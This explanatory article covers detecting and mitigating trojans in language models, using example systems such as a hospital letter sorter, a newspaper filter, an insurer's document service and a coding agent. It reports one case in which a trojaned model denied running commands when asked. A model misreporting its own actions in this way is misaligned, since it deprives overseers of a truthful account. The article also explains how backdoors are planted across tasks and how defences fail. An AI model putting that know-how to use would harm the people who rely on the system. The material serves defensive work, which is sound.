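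Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 letters and one contains a trigger. STRIP would flag about 500 clean letters and, depending on the trigger, would have a 5.5% to 71% chance of flagging the letter that contains it. Sending 500 letters to staff might be manageable, because a person would otherwise have read all 10,000, but blocking them automatically would be much worse. STRIP also needs a classifier with a fixed set of labels, and many mixtures per letter for a stable result. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* describes RAP, a related method that adds one specially prepared word and checks whether the model's confidence falls as it should on clean text. Cheng and colleagues observe that researchers have paid little attention to screening inputs for systems that generate text.

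### Comparing with a second model

A trojan that one attacker planted in one model should be absent from a model that someone else made. If both models process the same input, a large disagreement may reveal the trojan at the moment it acts, without anyone knowing the trigger. CleanGen applies this idea to every token of a generated answer. It compares the suspect model with a reference model in four steps:

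1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads them in a single pass and computes how probable it would have found each one.
3. For each token xₜ, the method computes the suspicion score s = P(xₜ) / P_ref(xₜ), where P is the suspect's probability and P_ref the reference's.
4. At the first token whose score is 20 or more, the method throws away that token and everything after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

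Suppose a trigger makes the suspect model write an unwanted line of code. The suspect model gives the first token of that line a probability of 0.95, but the reference model gives it 0.01. The score is the ratio of the two, 95, so the reference model's token replaces it. An ordinary word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 2 and stays.

Li and colleagues tested this on five trojaned models with 7 billion parameters each:

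| Target behaviour | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% |
| An inserted line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers in a multi-turn chat | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful answers in a single turn | 77% | 3% |

Scores on MT-Bench fell by less than 0.05 points out of ten at worst. On ordinary requests, the method replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average. Checking one token at a time would have taken 1.85 times as long. Checking 20 at a time would have taken 1.93 times as long, because a suspicious token early in a long batch wastes all the tokens after it. The hospital would also need enough memory to run both models.

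Li and colleagues made their reference models by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples, and they describe the reference as less capable than the suspect. If the suspect is specialised, for example in medicine, a general reference model may give a correct but unusual term a very low probability. CleanGen would then replace the term with a more ordinary one, and MT-Bench would not measure that loss.

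The threshold also makes the method a poor fit for labels. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a score of 20 is possible only if the reference gives the token 5% or less. If a trojan makes the suspect model label an urgent letter "routine", and the reference gives that label a 10% probability, the wrong label always passes.

The comparison fails if both models contain the same trojan, because they then give the attacker's token similar probabilities, the score stays close to 1 and CleanGen keeps the token. Li and colleagues tested reference models that had trojans of their own, and attacks still succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the two models' trojans always came from different attacks. They did not test pairs with the same trojan, and they acknowledge that the defence assumes the models don't share one.

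That assumption is hard to satisfy because the token-by-token comparison requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, which in practice favours a model from the same family. The hospital would naturally choose Meta's Llama, from which its medical model was derived. Comparing the two could expose a trojan that the medical publisher added, but not one that was already in Llama.

Comparing finished answers avoids the problem because the two models can have completely different designs. The hospital could have a second model, with no Llama ancestry, label the same letters, and staff could review every disagreement. If the models disagree on 6% of 1,000 letters a day, staff would read 60. A trojan would cause harm only when the second model made the same mistake on the same letter. This works well for labels and typed fields, but two sound models will word a free-text summary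 differently, so for summaries the hospital would have to compare particular facts or proposed actions.

The hospital should check the second model's lineage, because models with different brand names may be derived from the same earlier model. Even models with separate weights are not fully independent. Their makers may have collected the same poisoned web pages, or one maker may have trained on the other model's answers. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of containing a trojan, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000. Shared data raises that chance by an unknown amount.

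### Logs, gradual release and a replacement

The host system must write the log of what a trojan did, because the model's own account cannot be trusted as evidence. When Haryati and Zychlinski asked their trojaned model whether it had run any commands, it replied that it had no view of its own operations and did not disclose the command in any of ten trials. The hospital's log should contain each input and output, every tool call, the network lookups and the hash of the model in use. Because this log holds patient data, it needs the same protection as patient records.

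Someone also has to read the log. In the test with the approved list, the log recorded the refused lookups, but the agent finished its task as usual. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend planting fake credentials, known as canary secrets, where an agent could find them. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to log in with one almost certainly means it was stolen. A stored log is also useful later. If a researcher publishes the trigger a year from now, the hospital can search its old letters for it and find out which patients the trojan affected.

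Releasing the system gradually limits the damage while the hospital learns how the model behaves. The hospital can run the model for a month without acting on its labels, then use it in one department, then everywhere. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works against trojans. Like an accuracy test, a trial will probably miss a very rare trigger. If one letter in 1,000 contains the trigger, though, a trial with 5,000 letters has a 99% chance of including at least one. Even then, the trial exposes the trojan only if somebody notices the wrong label. It also can't expose a trojan that activates only on a date after the trial ends.

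When something goes wrong, the hospital needs another way to sort its letters that same day. Restoring last month's version may not be enough. Matsuoka warns that a rollback can fail if the agent's stored memory or plugins are also compromised, or if the agent's credentials let it change the backups. The hospital should therefore restore the chat template, adapters and stored memory along with the weights, from copies the agent has never been able to alter.

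An older version of the same model may contain the same trojan. A second model that already labels every letter for comparison is a better replacement, if the hospital has measured its accuracy when used alone. If neither model is safe to use, staff can read the letters in order of arrival, as they did before. The hospital should practise switching to the second model and to manual reading, because an untested replacement may fail when it is needed.

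## Why are these defences hard to carry out for a particular system?

The hospital's letter sorter is relatively easy to defend because it has only two possible outputs, staff can read any letter themselves, and its model derives from a known one that Meta still publishes. Few systems have all these advantages, and a defence that suits one system may be useless in another. Three invented examples illustrate this: a newspaper that screens readers' comments with a small classifier, an insurer whose staff ask a language model about company documents, and a software firm whose coding agent runs on a volunteer's compressed copy of a community model.

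### Why the integrator's own component gives little protection

The newspaper downloads an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, instead of writing a reply. BERT is the best-known example. The newspaper then adds a small classifier and trains it on comments its moderators have already judged, so that it labels each comment "toxic" or "non-toxic". In the notation of the first section, the encoder is f and the classifier is g. The attacker has never seen g, so one might expect the trojan to fail often.

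Ji and colleagues offered an explanation of why it usually doesn't, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models. The attacker trains the encoder to give a triggered text xₜ almost the same features as an average text of the class the attacker wants. In the language version, the training minimises the distance

Δ(xₜ) = ‖f(xₜ) − μ‖

where μ is the average of f(x) over texts of that class. The label will change if a shift in the features causes a roughly proportional shift in the output of g, a property that both papers call pseudo-linearity. Most added components have it because they are small. Many consist of a single layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

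Suppose g is exactly linear, so that g(v) = w·v + b, and let a positive score mean "toxic". Because μ is the average of the non-toxic comments' features, g(μ) equals the average of their scores. Any reasonably accurate classifier makes that average negative. So if the trigger moves an abusive comment's features to μ, that comment also gets a negative score, whatever w and b are.

Suppose an encoder produces only two features, v₁ and v₂. Toxic comments average (4, 1), non-toxic ones average (0, 3), and the trigger moves an abusive comment to (0.2, 2.9). Two newspapers have trained different classifiers on this encoder:

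| Classifier | Average toxic comment | Average non-toxic comment | Triggered abusive comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ − v₂ | 3 | −3 | −2.7 |
| 2v₁ − 4 | 4 | −4 | −3.6 |

Both newspapers would publish the abusive comment, although the attacker knew neither formula.

Real classifiers are only approximately linear, and a newspaper that also fine-tunes the encoder will change the features the encoder produces. Ji and colleagues present the argument as a possible explanation for their results, not a proof.

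Ji and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a more complex classifier would fix the problem. It is hard to train when labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for teams that reuse a model. It needs more computing power. The true relation between features and labels may also be close to linear, in which case a complex classifier that learns it well will behave much like a simple one. The design also limits any classifier, because the classifier receives only the features. If the trigger gives an abusive comment the features of a polite one, no classifier can separate the two.

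Simplifying the encoder instead can reduce accuracy. Ji and colleagues tried this on their face verification system by removing up to half of the filters, the units that detect visual patterns. In one setting, the full network had a 28% higher attack success rate than the version with half its filters, but its accuracy was also 13.3% higher.

Ordinary software tools don't solve the problem. Taint analysis, for example, tracks which data in a program an untrusted input has influenced. Ji and colleagues point out that it may mark everything in a neural network, because the network mixes its inputs so thoroughly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that models behave non-deterministically, their behaviour depends on other parts of the system, and one model can have several parents. Conventional supply-chain defences were not designed to handle any of these properties.

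### A trojan for more than one task

An attacker who uploads an encoder may not know whether a customer will moderate comments with it or answer questions. Zhang and colleagues designed the two-task BERT trojan from the previous section for this situation. For K possible tasks, the attacker prepares clean and poisoned examples of each and minimises two weighted sums:

L_clean = Σₖ λₖ · (error on clean examples of task k)

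L_trigger = Σₖ λₖ · (error on triggered examples of task k)

Here "error" on a triggered example means failing to produce the attacker's chosen output, and λₖ sets the importance of task k. The computing cost grows in proportion to K. The researchers gave both tasks equal weight. The attack success rate depended on the trigger and on which way the attacker wanted to change the label:

| Trigger | Question answering | Toxic comment passed as non-toxic | Non-toxic comment labelled toxic |
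|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 92.8% | 97.3% | 43.5% |
| Noun and verb | 97.1% | 53.0% | 49.7% |
| Noun and adjective | 96.6% | 97.0% | 48.2% |

The moderation system still worked well on clean comments, with an AUC of at least 0.975. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a trade-off between tasks explains why some of the moderation results are so much weaker. Even so, two of the three triggers got abuse past the newspaper's filter about 97% of the time.

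The experiment covered only partial tuning, in which the customer trains the added component and leaves the encoder unchanged, so full fine-tuning might weaken the trojan. The attacker also needed a list of tasks that included the right ones, so an unusual task may give some protection. But an attacker would probably list common uses such as moderation, document search and programming. With a chat model, the attacker has even less to guess, because the same model performs many tasks and its text often reaches the user or a tool with little processing in between.

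### How teams choose and check models in practice

Most of the defences in the earlier sections assume that someone has the time and skill to apply them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use such models in applications. They asked the developers how they verify which base model a checkpoint came from, and allowed several answers:

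| Method | Share of the 95 developers |
|---|---|
| Tags, model cards and other information on the hub | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 14.7% |
| No verification | 11.6% |

The most common way to check a model relies on information that the uploader can write freely. Only 14 of the 95 developers inspected the weights or audited the model themselves. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 9% to 23%. Only about 5% of invited developers replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so careful checking may be even rarer.

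Developers also worry more often about a model's performance and documentation than about its security. When Ajibode and colleagues asked developers for the three main risks of reusing a model, 42.1% chose performance that does not match the publisher's claims, 31.6% chose poor documentation, and only 18.9% chose security flaws in the weights or code. A defence that lowers accuracy or slows the system therefore worsens the most common concern to reduce one that fewer developers share. Even CleanGen, the comparison method described earlier, made generation take 1.3 times as long.

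Records are missing partly because publishers lack time. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. Among those who answered a question about obstacles, 64.1% said deadlines were often or always one of them. Of the developers, 45.3% named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's lineage, and 42.1% named information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers. Only 31.4% of those who answered had ever traced a model beyond its immediate parent.

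Developers who find gaps in the documentation often run small experiments or choose another model. Changing models can be a sound decision, but a small experiment on ordinary inputs will nearly always miss a trojan. Ajibode and colleagues found that when developers learn of a flaw in a parent model, both groups mainly test how their own model behaves instead of tracing which models depend on the flawed one. Testing works if the trigger is public, but otherwise a model may pass the tests and still contain the trojan.

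Code is more direct evidence than a survey because it records what developers did. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found that 3,757 of them (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one of 5,040 public GitHub repositories. Some uses are harmless. For instance, the most referenced model exists for automated software tests.

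Nguyen and colleagues then searched 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, for recurring ways of loading flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a hash check or any other check of the model's origin. Where the code did test a condition before loading, it did so for practical reasons, such as finding out whether the model was already on the machine. In 48 places, the code explicitly allowed the model's publisher to run Python files.

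A search for recurring patterns can miss the rare project that checks its models, and a company may check them outside the code. The analysis of loading code also covered harmful files and unsafe operations, not trojans in the weights. But a hash check is one of the easiest defences, and teams that skip it are unlikely to attempt a weight scan. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers of ordinary software get automatic warnings when a package they use has a known flaw. Developers get no comparable warning when their program loads a flagged model.

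Few teams have the necessary specialists. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on individual practitioners, whose awareness is generally low. Even those who know about the attacks struggle to assess their own systems, partly because universities teach so little about the subject. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains doubted whether the data scientists who build many AI systems had received any security training.

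A check also covers only the version that someone examined, so every update and converted copy needs its own check. Hugging Face has a tool that converts pickle models to safetensors and proposes the new file to the publisher, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* found that developers were not accepting these proposals. It also warns that an old file and a newer one in the same repository can give different results. Testing one file is therefore not enough if the team deploys the other.

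Better records would remove only some of this work. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes enforcing signed claims about how a model was trained and released, acknowledges that subtle trojans may still require validation designed for the task. The kind of validation that is possible depends on the system.

### The newspaper's comment filter

The newspaper receives 20,000 comments a day and employs two moderators. It has chosen an encoder that a stranger has already adapted to online comments. Anyone with an account can submit a comment, so an attacker who planted the trojan can use the trigger at any time. The attacker can also tell immediately whether it worked by checking whether the comment appears.

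Most individual mistakes do little harm. An abusive comment stays visible until a reader reports it, and a polite one waits for a moderator. Serious harm can come from a large number of mistakes, or from a single comment that contains a threat or a libel. There is no automatic way to get the correct label for each comment, but a moderator can judge most comments in seconds, so checking a sample is practical. If an attacker gets 100 abusive comments published in a day and the moderators read 200 of the 20,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Reports from readers should work better because far more people read the comments.

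Small encoders can also come in old file formats. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the flagged model with the most references outside testing was a small sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449 repositories. It was flagged for code that its pickle file could run, not for its weights. Only four of the 24 models that other people had fine-tuned from it had moved to safetensors.

Several of the tools described earlier don't fit this system well. Microsoft's leaked-text scanner works only on models that generate text, which rules out an encoder. Help Net Security reports that the base models in Cisco's lineage database started at 135 million parameters when the tool came out. The standard small version of BERT has about 110 million, so a database scan would not identify it, although the newspaper could still compare its model's weights with BERT's directly. STRIP, the input screen that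 looks for unusually confident labels, works on classifiers, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it would flag about 1,000 clean comments a day. At ten seconds each, moderators would spend nearly three hours a day checking them.

The newspaper's best defence is to replace the stranger's version with a filter it trains itself. It can download the original BERT, check the files and fine-tune the model on its archive of comments that moderators have already judged, which takes little compute for an encoder of this size. Any trojan in the original encoder would remain, but the newspaper would no longer rely on the stranger, the party it knows least about. Reader reports and random samples then cover some of the remaining risk, including the filter's ordinary mistakes.

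### The insurer's document service

The insurer has 40,000 documents and wants its staff to be able to ask questions about them. An embedding model turns every passage and every question into a list of numbers. The software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and passes them to a chat model, which writes the answer. The insurer runs both models on its own machines because the documents contain customers' details.

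Only employees type questions, but outsiders write much of what the chat model reads, because letters from customers, garages and lawyers end up in the collection. An attacker without an account can put a trigger in such a letter, though it takes effect only when an employee's question brings up that passage. If the trigger is a common insurance term, employees will type it in their own questions.

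A wrong answer could lead the insurer to refuse a valid claim. Unlike the newspaper, the insurer usually has a correct answer on file and can require the model to quote the passage it relied on. But a genuine sentence from a policy that expired last year would still pass this check.

The insurer also has two models to check, and one of them, the embedding model, is almost impossible to review by reading. It produces only numbers, so a trojan that pushes one document to the top of the results leaves no strange sentence for anyone to notice. A single malicious model may be enough for an attack to work. Ji and colleagues built a steering system from three image models and made one of them malicious. On the triggered scenes, the squared steering error was more than ten times its normal level. When the attack used all three camera images as triggers, the error was 2.68 times as large with three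 malicious models as with one. A document service is a very different system, but it also depends on every model in the chain.

If the insurer uses official releases from large publishers, it should be able to get the original files and sometimes a signature. The base version of the same chat model can serve as a reference model, but it would also contain any trojan introduced during the original pre-training. The leaked-text scanner applies to the chat model but not the embedding model.

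Most of the remaining protection comes from the service's design. The service needs no tools or internet access, and it should retrieve only documents that the employee asking is allowed to read. Each quotation should include the document's date and author, so staff can see when an answer is based on an outsider's letter. If 20 of 500 daily questions are about refusing a claim, an employee can open the source documents for those 20, and the insurer can ask a second model from another maker the same questions.

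### The software firm's coding agent

The software firm has 25 developers and doesn't want its source code to leave the building. *Security in a Workflow* (2026) reports that security practitioners in industry had similar reservations about sending sensitive code to proprietary hosted models. To fit a capable model on its own hardware, the firm downloads a 4-bit GGUF file. A laboratory trained the original model, one volunteer fine-tuned it for programming, and another volunteer quantised the result.

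Commercial products can also have such layers. Help Net Security gives the example of Composer 2, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor that was partly built on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5.

Besides its developers' requests, the agent reads source files, error messages, the documentation of outside packages and bug reports that strangers can file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software, adds more inputs. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), an account of an industry meeting, participants warned that tools able to pull in internal code and documents expand the supply chain in ways that are hard to see. The firm may even supply the trigger itself, since a company's name in a file path was enough to activate the trojan in the pre-training experiment by Hu and colleagues.

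This is the most dangerous of the three systems. An agent that can run commands could send out a password within seconds, and a security flaw in the firm's product could reach every customer.

Checking the code a model writes is also hard. Automated tests can show that a program does what the developers asked, but a program with a hidden flaw can pass them all. Comparing the code with a second model's version doesn't help much, because two sound programs for the same task may share almost no lines. Code scanners find only known types of flaw.

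The firm can probably identify the laboratory's original model, but a trojan would be hard to isolate by comparing the two sets of weights, because the difference also includes the programming volunteer's training and the rounding from quantisation. The methods that look for triggers in weight changes have worked on small models, without quantisation. The quantised file also has its own chat template, which someone has to read as code.

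The firm can first simplify the problem by relying on fewer people. If the programming volunteer also published the full-precision weights, the firm can quantise them itself and no longer depend on the second volunteer. It should also measure how much better the community version performs on the firm's code than the laboratory's own release. If the difference is small, the firm can use the official model, which involves neither volunteer, and lose little performance.

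Whatever model it chooses, the firm should run the agent in an isolated environment that holds no real credentials and can reach only approved addresses. Developers can't study every line as if an attacker had written it, so they need to know which code to check most closely. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) singles out infrastructure templates, access-control code and the files that control how software is built and released. It proposes that agents submit evidence that any change to these files satisfies the firm's security rules, and that a separate checker verify this evidence before the change takes effect. This is still a research proposal, but the firm can already apply a simpler version by requiring a second developer to approve changes to those files.

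### A model behind an API

Suppose the software firm sends requests over the internet to a provider's API instead of running its own model. The provider must then guard against fake uploads, harmful pickles and altered chat templates, and it probably has more security staff than the firm. But the firm can no longer use any defence that needs the model's weights, including hashes, weight scans and cleaning. The same *Threat Landscape* paper observes that most programming of this kind already relies on closed models behind APIs.

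The firm can't tell from the model's name whether the weights have stayed the same. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) explains that many API names are moving aliases, so the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters behind a name without notice. The paper recommends requesting a dated version and recording it, which is the API equivalent of pinning a commit. The firm still has to trust the provider to keep that version unchanged, because it has no copy of the weights to hash.

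Providers also withdraw dated versions of their models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a commercial system that handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month, reports that providers retire proprietary models about every 12 months. The system's operators then have little time to choose and evaluate a replacement, and doing this by hand is prohibitively expensive. A year of using the old model without problems gives them little evidence about the new one.

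The firm can still restrict the agent's permissions, review its changes and log its commands, because these measures don't require access to the weights. It can also keep a second provider ready, and ask in the contract for notice of model changes and security incidents. However, it now has to send its source code to an outside provider, which it had chosen a local model to avoid.

### The four systems compared

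| | Comment filter | Document service | Local coding agent | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply a trigger | Anyone with an account | Employees, and outsiders whose letters are in the collection | Developers, and anyone whose text the agent reads | The same people as in a local version |
| Cost of a wrong output | Usually low for one comment, high for a flood or a libel | A valid claim refused, or private details disclosed | Stolen credentials, or a flaw in every customer's copy | Depends on the application |
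| Correct answer to check against | A moderator's judgement, within seconds | Usually in the documents, but a real quotation can be the wrong one | Tests for function, none that proves security | Depends on the application |
| Files available | Encoder, sometimes only as a pickle | Embedding model and chat model, often official releases | One quantised file with a built-in template | None |
| Reference model | The original encoder | The publisher's base model, which may share a trojan | The laboratory's original, obscured by fine-tuning and rounding | None, but another provider's answers can serve as a comparison |
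| Defences that remain | Training a filter from the original encoder, random samples, reader reports | No tools or internet access, dated quotations, human review of refusals | Fewer parties in the chain, isolation, approved addresses, close review of critical files | Dated versions, limited permissions, logs, a contract, a second provider |
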